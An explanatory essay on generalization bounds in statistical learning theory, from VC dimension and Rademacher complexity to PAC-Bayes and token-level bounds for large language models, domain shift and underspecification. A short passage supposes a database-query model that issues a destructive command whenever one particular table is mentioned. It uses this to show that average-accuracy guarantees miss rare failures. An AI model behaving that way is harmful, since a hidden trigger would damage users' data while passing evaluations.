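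*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Write the functions' answers as +1 and −1, give each of the n examples a random sign σᵢ, and look for the function that agrees best with the signs. The Rademacher complexity is the average, over all random signs, of

(1/n) · max over h of ( σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ) ).

The Rademacher complexity of a single function is zero, because its agreements and disagreements with the random signs cancel on average. The class of all ±1-valued functions has complexity 1 on any set of distinct inputs, because for any assignment of signs it contains a function that matches them all. A class of two functions, "always +1" and "always −1", has complexity 0.375 on four examples and about 0.08 on a hundred.

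*Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2023) shows that the largest excess of expected error over training error, averaged over samples, is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. For yes-or-no answers, the losses have half the complexity of the functions, so the bound equals the functions' complexity. For the two constant functions, this average excess is therefore at most 8 points on a hundred examples. For the class of all functions, the bound is 100 points, which is vacuous. Unlike VC dimension, Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs that occur, so it can give a tighter bound when those inputs are hard to shatter.

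### Why a better proof would not help

Sutherland shows that no proof can remove the dependence on the class from these upper bounds if we assume nothing about the source. If the class has VC dimension d, then for every learner given at most d/2 examples there is a source, labelled by some function in the class, on which the learner's error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The source draws uniformly from 2n points that the class shatters, and a coin toss fixes each point's label. Because the class shatters the points, some function in it matches every label. The learner sees at most n of the points, and whatever method it uses, it is right on average half the time on the rest. At least half the points are unseen, so its error averages at least 1/4 over all possible labellings and training samples. At least one labelling therefore gives an average error of at least 1/4 over training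 samples. Since the error can't exceed 1, it must be above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 for that labelling.

This is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, so called because no learner succeeds on every source. For the class of all functions on 20 inputs, it applies to any learner with up to 524,288 examples. For larger samples, Sutherland proves that some source makes the error exceed (d − 1)/(32n) with probability above 1%. Doubling the VC dimension therefore roughly doubles the number of examples needed to lower this bound to a given level.

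Together, the upper and lower bounds give the *fundamental theorem of statistical learning*. A class of yes-or-no functions is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. In the quantitative version that Sterkenburg reports, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best function lies between two constant multiples of

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

The lower bounds concern the worst source for each learner, and real sources are rarely that hard to learn from. Sterkenburg notes that much smaller samples were enough in practice in experiments as early as 1992. If we know something about the source, a large class may be learnable from far fewer examples than its VC dimension requires in the worst case.

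Sutherland also warns against reading too much into such theorems. In a 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues inferred from a related theorem about computing time that human-like AI is extremely unlikely in the next few decades. Sutherland reads the theorem as implying that every fast learning algorithm fails on some source, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. It doesn't settle whether human-like behaviour is such a source. Some sources are easy to learn, such as one whose answer is always "banana please".

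### The same effect in program synthesis

Larger classes also require more examples in *program synthesis*, where a tool searches for a program that meets a logical specification. A grammar determines which programs the tool may write, so the hypothesis class is the set of functions the grammar can express. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) studies a method in which the tool proposes a program and a checker either proves it correct or returns a counterexample. The tool adds the counterexample to its examples and tries again. The method doesn't use random sampling, and the final program must be correct on every input.

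A counting argument explains the theorem of Padhi and colleagues. A deterministic tool returns at most one program for each sequence of examples it might receive. If the grammar can express more functions than there are sequences of up to m examples, there are some functions the tool can never return after m or fewer examples. So for every such tool, some solvable problem can't be solved with m examples, even if the checker picks the most helpful ones.

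With four switches, there is one empty sequence of examples, 32 sequences of one example and 960 of two. The 168 monotone functions outnumber the 33 sequences of at most one example, so with a grammar for these functions, every tool needs at least two examples on some problem. The 1,882 threshold functions outnumber the 993 sequences of at most two examples, so with a grammar for them, every tool needs at least three on some problem. With a grammar for all 65,536 functions, every tool needs examples of all 16 switch settings on some problem.

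Padhi and colleagues also ran five tools on 180 problems, using six increasingly expressive grammars. Each problem was to find a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time a program goes round a loop. Every tool failed on some problems that it had solved with a smaller grammar. CVC4 failed on 21 such problems once the grammar included multiplication by a constant.

When a larger grammar slowed down the tool LoopInvGen, the number of rounds of proposing and checking stayed the same in 67% of cases and rose in 27%. Most of the slowdown therefore came from having more programs to search, and only part of it from needing more examples. On one problem, LoopInvGen found no solution with the smallest grammar. It needed 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds with the second-smallest, and 88 rounds and 68 seconds with the largest.

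### When the small class is the wrong one

A small class gives a tight bound, but it may contain no good function. Sterkenburg splits the expected error of the returned function into two parts. The *approximation error* is the expected error of the best function in the class, and the *estimation error* is how much higher the returned function's expected error is. More examples reduce only the estimation error.

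Suppose the true rule is "an odd number of the 20 switches are on", and all settings of the switches are equally likely. Any conjunction that leaves out at least one switch is wrong on exactly half the settings, and one that uses all 20 does better by at most about one setting in a million. With 20,000 examples, the guarantee still holds that the learner will probably come within five percentage points of the best conjunction's error rate, but the function it learns is no more accurate than random guessing.

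Padhi and colleagues avoided this problem by running copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different grammar, and taking the first solution. With this method, larger sets of grammars tended to reduce the number of failures. Sutherland's *Nonuniform Learning* (2024) describes the statistical counterpart, *structural risk minimization*. The designer splits a large class into a sequence of smaller ones, H₁, H₂ and so on, where Hₖ might be the decision trees of depth k. Each Hₖ gets a weight wₖ, and the weights add up to at most one.

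The union bound then allots the share wₖδ of the failure probability to class Hₖ. If the classes are finite, every function in Hₖ has a gap of at most

√( (ln|Hₖ| + ln(1/wₖ) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

The learner returns the function with the smallest sum of training error and gap. It chooses a function from a later, larger class only if that function's lower training error makes up for its larger gap.

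Learning without knowing the right class in advance takes surprisingly few extra examples. A typical weight for class k is 6/(π²k²), which gives the tenth class a weight of about 0.006 and makes ln(1/wₖ) equal to 5.1. If the tenth class contains a perfect function and we want 5% error, the weighting adds about 100 examples to the number needed when the class is known in advance.

The designer can even give every function its own weight. For example, the designer can describe functions in a binary language in which no description is the beginning of another, and give a function with a b-bit description the weight 2^(−b). With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 6 points for a function described in 100 bits, 19 points for 1,000 bits and 59 points for 10,000 bits. The designer has to choose the language before seeing the data. Sutherland compares this requirement to the rules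 of a website that hosts contests for writing the shortest program, which by default ban languages created after a contest began.

Such guarantees extend to classes of infinite VC dimension, but they are weaker. A class is *non-uniformly learnable* if some learner can come close to any given function in it after enough examples, and the number needed may depend on the function. The designer can prove the inequality before training, but how much it guarantees depends on which function training returns.

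Structural risk minimization also favours simple functions too strongly if loose bounds make the estimated gaps too large. Sutherland notes that practitioners usually try several classes and compare the results on separate data instead.

### Simplicity relative to a class

Weighting functions by description length does not prove Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be right. If we take any fixed function f of the 20 switches, however irregular, and reverse every conjunction's answer wherever f is on, the resulting 3.5 billion functions may have no short descriptions. Sutherland points out that this kind of change doesn't affect the VC dimension. It also doesn't change the number of functions, so 500 examples are still enough if the true rule is among the new functions.

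Sterkenburg therefore defends a preference for simple classes rather than simple functions, and only as a means to an end. A guarantee of coming close to the best function in a class requires the class to have finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. So anyone who wants such a guarantee has a reason to express their prior knowledge of the problem in as simple a class as that knowledge allows. If prior knowledge were ignored, this reasoning would favor a class with a single function, which has VC dimension 0 but leaves nothing to learn.

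This justification is relative to the class. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, objected in 1999 that the theory offers no guidance on which small class to choose. Sterkenburg agrees, and accepts that no class can be justified for every possible source. But he argues that the guarantee is still useful to someone with reasons to trust a particular class, because they can use it to decide how to learn with that class. Structural risk minimization needs weaker assumptions, but the designer must still choose the sequence of classes and their weights before seeing the data.

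## Statistical guarantees for neural networks and language models

The bounds so far depend on a class that is small for the amount of data, or on ranking the functions before seeing the data. Neural networks often have far more weights than training examples, but many still predict well on new data. An experiment published in 2016 made it hard to believe the long-standing explanation that the architecture, or penalties added during training, kept the networks from using most of their capacity.

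### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomly relabeled the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR10, a dataset with ten categories. An image network called Inception, with 1,649,402 weights, still learned the random label of every training photograph. It classified 9.78% of new photographs correctly, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also labeled every training photograph correctly, but it got 85.75% of new ones right.

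Training on the random labels took at most a few times longer than training on the true ones, with no change to the network or the training settings. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

This makes any bound for the whole class vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing better than guessing. Since the networks match random labels almost perfectly, their Rademacher complexity is close to 1 and the bound on the gap is close to 100 percentage points. VC bounds don't help either. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that a neural network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights, so these bounds need at least as many examples as weights, whereas Inception had 33 weights per example.

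A network doesn't have to be large to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each. The first d weights turn each input into a single number, and are chosen so that no two inputs get the same one. We then sort the inputs by this number and give each its own ReLU unit, which switches on just below that input's number and stays on for all higher ones. We can set the n output weights one at a time, starting from the lowest input, because each new unit corrects the output for its own input without changing the outputs for earlier ones. The remaining n weights are the switching points. For CIFAR10 the total is 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth as many as Inception has.

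*Weight decay*, which penalises large weights, and *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the training images, didn't explain most of Inception's accuracy either. Using both raised its accuracy on new photographs only from 85.75% to 89.05%. With weight decay, Inception could still fit the random labels, although another network, AlexNet, could not.

Another approach is to analyse the training algorithm instead of the class, by measuring how much its result can change when one training example is replaced by another. If the change is always small, the gap between training and test error is small too. But the standard version of this measure, *uniform stability*, doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't explain why a network trained on true labels generalises and one trained on random labels doesn't.

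### Counting only the functions that training reaches

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random labels are evidence against the claim that training can only ever reach a small, simple set of functions. If that claim were true, the gap between training and test error would be small for random labels too. Since nobody can predict random labels, the networks would then do badly on the training set as well, but they do well on it. This counts against the simplest argument for a bound that covers only the small part of the class reached by training on real photographs.

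The reachable set might still be small for real data. After 2016 many researchers tried to describe it through the size of the trained weights, for example their distance from their random starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested bounds of this kind on a five-layer network that reads handwritten digits. As the number of examples m grew, the error on new digits fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, ten times as many examples reduce the error by more than 60% but make the bound nearly five times as large. The bounds grew partly because they contain the product of the layers' spectral norms, which also limits a network's Lipschitz constant and which grew in proportion to m. The effect was strongest when training used very small batches of examples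 and weakened with larger ones.

Nagarajan and Kolter showed that a better description of the reachable set does not always solve the problem. *Uniform convergence* means bounding the gap for every function in a set at once, as the union bound does. They constructed learning problems where this approach fails even for the smallest set that could work, which contains only the functions that training returns on typical samples.

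The simplest case is a linear classifier, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Each input has one informative coordinate, equal to the label (+1 or −1) times 0.0316, and a million coordinates of random noise that together form a vector of length 1. The learner gets its weights by multiplying each of a hundred training examples by its label and adding up the results, as one step of gradient descent from zero would do. It predicts +1 if the weighted sum of an input's coordinates is positive and −1 if it is negative.

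For a new example, the informative coordinate contributes 100 × 0.0316², or 0.1, to the score in the right direction. The noise contributes only about 0.01 either way, because random directions in a million dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the classifier is almost never wrong on new data. But if we take a training example and reverse the sign of its noise, the reversed noise is exactly opposite to the noise the classifier stored from that example, and it contributes −1. The score is then 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

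Reversing the noise in every example of any training set gives a mirror-image set that was just as likely to be drawn. Training on the mirror-image set would have produced a function that is almost perfect on new data but wrong on every example in the original set. Because training can reach that function, a bound that covers all reachable functions has to allow for a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between error on the training set and error on new data. The function that training actually returned has a gap of almost zero.

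Nagarajan and Kolter prove similar results for a wide ReLU network and for an infinitely wide network with a different activation function. Their results don't cover training with explicit penalties such as weight decay, where uniform convergence may still work. The results also don't show that uniform convergence fails for any network in use, because the proofs use artificial data.

### Why no formula is tight for every learner and source

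Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that once the class is too rich for the sample, no formula can closely estimate the true error from the training examples and the learned function for every learning algorithm and every source of data. This includes formulas that are not based on uniform convergence.

The four switches from earlier show why. Suppose all 16 settings are equally likely, the training set gives the output for eight of them, and the learner returns a function f that fits all eight. The error of f is zero if the true rule is f itself, but 50% if the true rule is f with its answers reversed on the other eight settings. The formula's inputs, the examples and f, are the same in both cases, so it returns the same number. That number must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

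The general theorem applies whenever the VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples. Gastpar and colleagues show that any formula computed from the examples and the learned function then misses the true error by about 12.5 points or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and source. The theorem covers networks with more than twice as many weights as examples, if their VC dimension is at least the number of weights. Gastpar and colleagues call a setting "overparameterized" if no algorithm can learn reliably from a sample of the given size across all the sources considered, regardless of the number of weights.

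Including a full description of the training algorithm in the formula helps in some cases. An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same function learns nothing, but it is easy to assess because its training error is a good estimate of its true error. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm performs well on certain families of sources, no bound for it can be tight for all sources.

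One such family consists of *parity rules*, each of which depends on whether an odd number of switches in a chosen set are on. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all settings. If there are too few examples to determine the true rule, a learner that guesses one has an error rate of either 0% or 50%, and the data can't show which. The best estimate of that error rate is 25%, which is off by 25 percentage points in either case. With 11 labels instead of two, two different rules of the corresponding kind disagree on ten elevenths of the inputs, and the unavoidable estimation error rises to about 45 points.

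The theorems don't rule out bounds that are tight for a particular algorithm on particular sources, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend looking for these. The theorems also don't cover estimates from a separate validation set, which measure the error directly but don't explain why an algorithm generalises.

### Paying for information instead of counting functions

The most successful bounds for large networks replace the count of functions with a *prior*, which assigns the functions weights that add up to one. The binary languages in the previous section were an example, because a function described in b bits had weight 2^(−b). With these weights, the bound depends on the length of the learned function's description and not on the number of other functions in the class.

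For the formula to give a useful guarantee, a large network's description has to be very short. Writing each of Inception's weights with 32 bits takes about 53 million bits. With the 50,000 CIFAR10 photographs and 95% confidence, the formula then gives a gap of about 1,900 percentage points. Reducing the gap to ten points would require a description of at most about 1,400 bits.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this idea to networks whose weights are random. The designer chooses a prior distribution P over networks before seeing the data. Training returns a second distribution Q, and whenever somebody uses the system it draws a network from Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

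average expected loss ≤ average training loss + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ),

where the averages are over networks drawn from Q. The term KL(Q‖P) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much information it takes to get from P to Q. If Q always returns a single function h, and the functions can be listed, it equals ln(1/P(h)), which is the description length again.

Randomizing the weights shortens the description when their exact values don't matter much. Suppose the prior P spreads one weight evenly between −1 and 1. If the network works only when the weight lies in a particular interval of width 0.2, this weight adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the divergence. If any value in an interval of width 1 works, it adds only about 0.7. A weight that has no effect on the training loss adds nothing, because Q can give it the same distribution as P does.

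Dziugaite and Roy chose Q to minimize such a bound and obtained the first non-vacuous values for networks with many more weights than examples. Their guarantee applies to the random network, not to the ordinary one that training produced first. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds on the ordinary network are also nearly vacuous for the artificial problems described above.

The choice of prior can change a bound a great deal. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) shows this with prompts that instruct a language model to decide whether comments contain hate speech. The model's weights stay fixed, so the "learned function" is the prompt that a search procedure finds. The prior is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt's text.

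One search optimised only for accuracy and found a 30-word prompt that got 8.7% of the training comments wrong, but the prompt was so improbable that the bound on its error was 95%. Another search minimised the bound itself and found "Is this hate speech?", which got 13.1% of the training comments wrong. Given an introductory sentence saying that a classification prompt about hate speech would follow, the language model assigned this prompt a probability of about one in 37 million. That is high for a prompt, so the bound was lower, at 46.8%. Both bounds assume the same sample of 160 comments. On new comments, the short prompt was wrong 11.2% of the time and the long one 14.1%. The bound therefore ranked the two prompts correctly, although 46.8% is barely better than the 50% error rate of a coin toss.

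### A bound that improves with scale

A language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in *nats*. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 11 nats.

Language models raise a difficulty that image networks don't, because the tokens in a text depend on each other. Treating each document as one example restores independence, but modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, report that Lotfi and colleagues still obtained non-vacuous document-level bounds in 2024, but only by compressing the models more than a hundredfold,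 which badly damaged their performance. Lotfi and colleagues then used individual tokens instead. For each position in the training text, they compared the model's loss on the actual next token with its average loss if that token were drawn again after the same preceding text. This gives as many terms as there are tokens, and the terms need not be independent.

Finzi and colleagues tighten the token-level bound. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and V tokens in its vocabulary, they prove that with high probability

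expected loss of a modified copy ≤ training loss + C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + quantization gap.

The *complexity* C is the length of the copy's description in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. If the copy stores each parameter with b bits, then apart from a negligible term

C = (N/D)·b·ln 2.

Rounding the parameters to b bits slightly raises the training loss, and this increase is called the *quantization gap*. Using fewer bits lowers C but widens the gap, so the best b balances the two.

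The *smoothing* term √(2C) comes from a second change to the model. A language model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero, so its loss has no upper limit, and a bound of this type needs one. The copy therefore mixes in a small share α of random guessing, so that every token gets a probability of at least α/V. The best share is about C/(1 + C), or 10% when C is 1/9.

The *loss variation* Σ measures how far the losses on individual tokens deviate from the losses expected under the model's own probabilities. Averages converge faster when the quantities being averaged vary less. Because the bound accounts for this, its leading term can be C·ln V, compared with ln V·√(C/2) in the earlier token-level bound. For C = 1/9, this reduces the term from about 2.6 nats to 1.2.

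Finzi and colleagues give an example with typical values, in which 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 make C about 1/9.

| Term | Reason for it | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C·ln V | Length of the description | 1.22 |
| Σ·√C, with Σ = 1/10 | Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Mixing in random guesses | 0.47 |
| Quantization gap | Rounding the parameters | 0.10 |
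| Total | | about 1.8 |

The training loss of such a model is around 2 nats, so the copy's expected loss is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8 nats. A model that always split its probability evenly among about 7 tokens, including the correct one, would have a loss of 2 nats. A loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to about 45 tokens, and random guessing corresponds to all 50,000. The example assumes slightly less loss variation than the experiments found, where it stayed above 0.27. Correcting for this would add less than 0.1 nats to the bound.

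The experiments used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data are public. Finzi and colleagues stored the parameters with 4 bits each, and dropped the largest model because the rounding failed on it. The bound fell as the models grew, even though a model with a hundred times as many parameters belongs to a class whose members take a hundred times as many bits to describe. A larger class therefore does not always have a weaker guarantee.

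This is partly because the training data grew along with the models. The Pythia models in the experiment had about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best ratio for a given amount of computation. At a fixed ratio, C doesn't depend on model size, and the two largest terms total about 2.0 nats for every model in the family. Doubling the parameters without adding data would raise these terms to about 3.7 nats, so more parameters for the same data still weaken the guarantee, as in the previous section.

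A constant C would only keep the guarantee from getting worse. The bound improved because the larger models had lower training loss, their losses varied less, and rounding degraded them less. These are properties of the functions that training returned, so they can be measured only after training. Many other functions in the same class would have a far worse bound.

There is also evidence that C itself should fall. Suppose a sender transmits the training text token by token, while sender and receiver train identical copies of the model on what has been sent so far. Sending each token takes as many nats as the current model's loss on it, and the receiver ends up with both the text and the trained model. Sending the text would have taken fewer nats if the final model had been available from the start, and the difference is an estimate of how much information the model contains. For Pythia,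 this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so information per training token falls as models grow. The estimate gives worse bounds than counting bits at Pythia's sizes, but should start to give better ones at around 20 billion parameters. It isn't a strict limit, because it assumes that the final model provides the shortest way to encode the text. Finzi and colleagues point out that it also doesn't explain why the loss falls along such a curve.

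The token-level guarantee applies only to alternative next tokens after passages from the training text, so it doesn't cover new documents or continuations of the model's own earlier output.

### Bounds for fine-tuned and unmodified models

Developers now train many language models further by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for this kind of training on models with billions of parameters. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, which counts as known in advance, so the description has to cover only the changes that training made to it.

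Ordinary fine-tuning changes too much for this to work, even with *LoRA*, a common method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. So the researchers trained a "teacher" with LoRA and then a "student" to imitate it. The student's change to a weight matrix depends on only 16 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The bound doesn't depend on how training found these numbers, so the teacher's much larger capacity does not loosen it.

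With m training questions, n sampled answers to each and a description of c bits, the student's expected accuracy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than its average accuracy on the training questions minus

(1 + 1/√n)·√( (c·ln 2 + 2·ln c + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

The factor 1 + 1/√n is needed because a language model's output is partly random. The proof treats the random numbers as part of the input, so each answer is a fixed function of the question and those numbers. Scoring all the training questions would have taken too long, so the researchers scored 4,096 of them with 64 answers each, which made the guarantee slightly weaker.

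The tests covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with 438,908 to 2,544,390 training examples. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's measured accuracy and 6–11% below the student's. In mathematics, the penalty for description length was 7–8%. By the formula, this corresponds to a description of roughly 7,000 bits, less than a kilobyte, for everything the student had learned. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy.

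The guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same source as the training questions. The proof also needs a base model that doesn't depend on the particular questions drawn. If the base model's training data included some of them, which is possible with public collections, the guarantee no longer strictly applies. Zhu and colleagues also note that nobody has shown that models hundreds of times larger can be compressed enough without losing accuracy.

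Each of these guarantees applies to a compressed, smoothed or randomised copy of the network. Bazinet and colleagues also certify the original, using a simpler *surrogate* and unlabelled data that neither network has trained on. The unlabelled data is enough to bound how often the two networks disagree. If the surrogate is wrong on at most 20% of inputs and the networks disagree on at most 15%, the original is wrong on at most 35%.

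For a ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the measured error was 5.84%, and a bound computed with a compressed surrogate was 35.06%, at roughly 98% confidence or better. An older bound based on the size of the weights was 3.8 × 10²¹%. The best surrogate lowered the bound to 17.36%. The researchers trained it on a random part of the data and measured its error on the rest, so its complexity did not enter the calculation. They also bounded the loss of two small language models that classify product reviews. The older model, GPT-2, had a measured loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152, on a scale that ends at 0.18.

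Testing on fresh labelled data usually gives a tighter bound than any of these methods. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, concede this about their own bound. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and count the entries in use instead of the model's parameters. For GPT-2 Small, their bound is 14.84 bits per token, against 15.62 for random guessing. The measured loss of their modified model was about 7.4 bits, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to its loss on their 70,000 held-out sequences would have added less than 0.1 bits to that figure. Their bound is meant to connect good performance with a compact internal representation.

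Even with no slack, a bound of this kind guarantees only average accuracy, so a model can satisfy it and still fail badly on rare inputs. Suppose a model that writes database queries produces a destructive command whenever a request mentions one particular table, and one request in 10,000 does. This lowers its average accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, far less than the 6–11% by which the best current bounds fall short of measured accuracy.

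## What the training data leave undecided

If a company adopts the database model with the destructive command, and its staff mention the dangerous table in one of every ten requests instead of one in 10,000, the same function will be wrong at least 10% of the time. The statistical guarantee holds only for the source that supplied the training data.

The functions in a class that agree with all the training data form its *version space*. Enlarging the class can add functions to the version space but can't remove any. If two functions in the version space disagree on an input, the data don't determine the correct output for that input. With the full class on four switches, this was true of every unlabelled setting. A good test score is also little evidence about such inputs if the source rarely produces them.

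Even a tiny class can leave serious ambiguity. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe an epidemic model with two adjustable numbers, the daily transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.2 with a D of 10 gives growth of about 10% a day, and so does a β of 1.1 with a D of 1. In a city of a million people, the model's equations give a peak of about 153,000 people infected at once for the first pair, but only about 4,300 for the second. Epidemiologists choose between such pairs using evidence other than case counts. If studies of patients show that D is 10, the class shrinks and only one value of β fits.

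### When the inputs come from somewhere else

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error of a function that people train on one source and use on another, such as a spam filter trained on some users' email and given to a new user. Call the training source S and the new source T. Every function h in the class satisfies

error on T ≤ error on S + ½·d(S, T) + λ.

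The *divergence* term ½·d(S, T) is the largest difference, over all pairs of functions in the class, between the rate at which the two functions disagree on S and the rate at which they disagree on T. The *joint error* λ is the smallest sum of error on S and error on T that any single function in the class achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the function with the smallest total error on S and T. On T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Moving from T to S changes their rate of disagreement by at most the divergence term. On S, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

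As the class grows, the minimum over functions can only fall and the maximum over pairs of functions can only rise. So a larger class is more likely to contain a function that works on both sources, but also more likely to contain two functions that look alike on S and differ on T.

Suppose S supplies the even numbers from 0 to 998 and T the odd numbers from 1 to 999, each with equal probability, so the two sources have no input in common. Two rules of the form "on when x is at least t" disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, in which the counts of even and odd numbers differ by at most one. Each source has 500 numbers, so the divergence term is 1/500, or 0.002. If the true rule is "on when x is at least 400", then λ is zero, and a rule of this form with 1% error on the even numbers has at most 1.2% error on the odd ones.

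The table compares this class with two larger ones. It also gives λ for a more irregular true rule, which is on for 0 and 1, off for 2 and 3, on for 4 and 5, and so on.

| Class | Divergence term | λ, true rule "at least 400" | λ, true rule in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On when x is at least t" | 0.002 | 0 | 1 |
| Up to 100 switches between on and off | about 0.2 | 0 | about 0.8 |
| All functions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

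For the rule in pairs, enlarging the class increases the divergence by as much as it reduces λ, and the bound never falls below about 100%.

If the class contains every function, the bound is vacuous for any two sources that don't overlap, because some pair of functions agrees on every input from S and disagrees on every input from T, which makes the divergence term 1. A better proof couldn't avoid this, because labels from S can't distinguish the two functions. For each input from T, one of them is wrong, so at least one has an error of 50% or more on T. Sources often don't overlap in practice, since photographs from two cameras are almost never identical pixel for pixel.

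Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs when the class has finite VC dimension. The allowance for sampling error again grows with the class. With 10,000 inputs from each source and 95% confidence, it is 19 percentage points for VC dimension 1 and 82 for VC dimension 21. Estimating λ requires labels from T, which are usually missing, so users of the bound have to assume that some function in the class does well on both sources.

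### Counting mistakes on any sequence

Another kind of guarantee needs no random source at all. The learner receives inputs one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. It answers each one and then finds out the right answer. The *halving algorithm* keeps the whole version space and answers by majority vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining functions were wrong, and the algorithm discards them. If the class contains a function that is always right, the algorithm never discards that one, so it makes at most

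log₂|H|

mistakes, however long the sequence and however strange the inputs.

The limit on mistakes is 31 for the conjunctions on 20 switches and 1,048,576, one for every setting, for all functions of 20 switches. For a class whose members need ten billion bits each, roughly the size of a network with 625 million 16-bit weights, the limit is ten billion. A system that answered one question per second could be wrong every time for 317 years without exceeding that limit. No computer could take a vote among the 2^10,000,000,000 functions in such a class.

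Even a small limit on mistakes does not determine when they happen or how much harm they do. A wrong label on a holiday photograph and a wrong dose of medicine each count as one mistake. The essay *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* raises this objection and adds that the one mistake may happen on a pivotal decision if the learner has seen nothing like it before. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the same difficulty as an open problem for training AI systems. Continued training during use bounds average performance, but single errors remain possible, and in some settings a single error could cause large-scale harm. One open question in the agenda is whether developers could apply such training to a system's proposed actions before it carries them out.

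A learner could also use *active learning*, searching for an input where the remaining functions are evenly split and asking a person for the answer. If it always finds such an input, it can finish with about log₂|H| questions and no mistakes. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* describes a class for which this does not work. The class contains one basic function and, for every input, a copy that differs from the basic function on that input alone. If the basic function is the right one, each question eliminates only one copy.

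With 20 switches, this class has 1,048,577 members, far fewer than the conjunctions, but confirming the basic function takes 1,048,576 questions. The halving algorithm makes at most one mistake on the same class. But if the right function is one of the copies, the mistake happens at the copy's exceptional input, which may come after any number of correct answers. The database model with one dangerous table is an example.

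### Identical training, different behaviour

These constructions show what could go wrong in principle. D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in working systems. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many functions that do equally well on new data from the same source. They trained the same model many times on the same data, changing only small details, usually the random seed, which sets the starting weights among other things. After confirming that the trained models scored nearly the same on ordinary test data, they tested all of them on harder inputs.

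One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a separate collection of about 300 million images. The harder inputs were heavily altered photographs and ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs (standard deviation between copies) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
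| Accuracy on pixelated photographs | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy on photographs with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| How often two copies disagree, ordinary photographs in ObjectNet's categories | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| How often two copies disagree, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The ResNet copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs gave little indication of its score on the altered ones.

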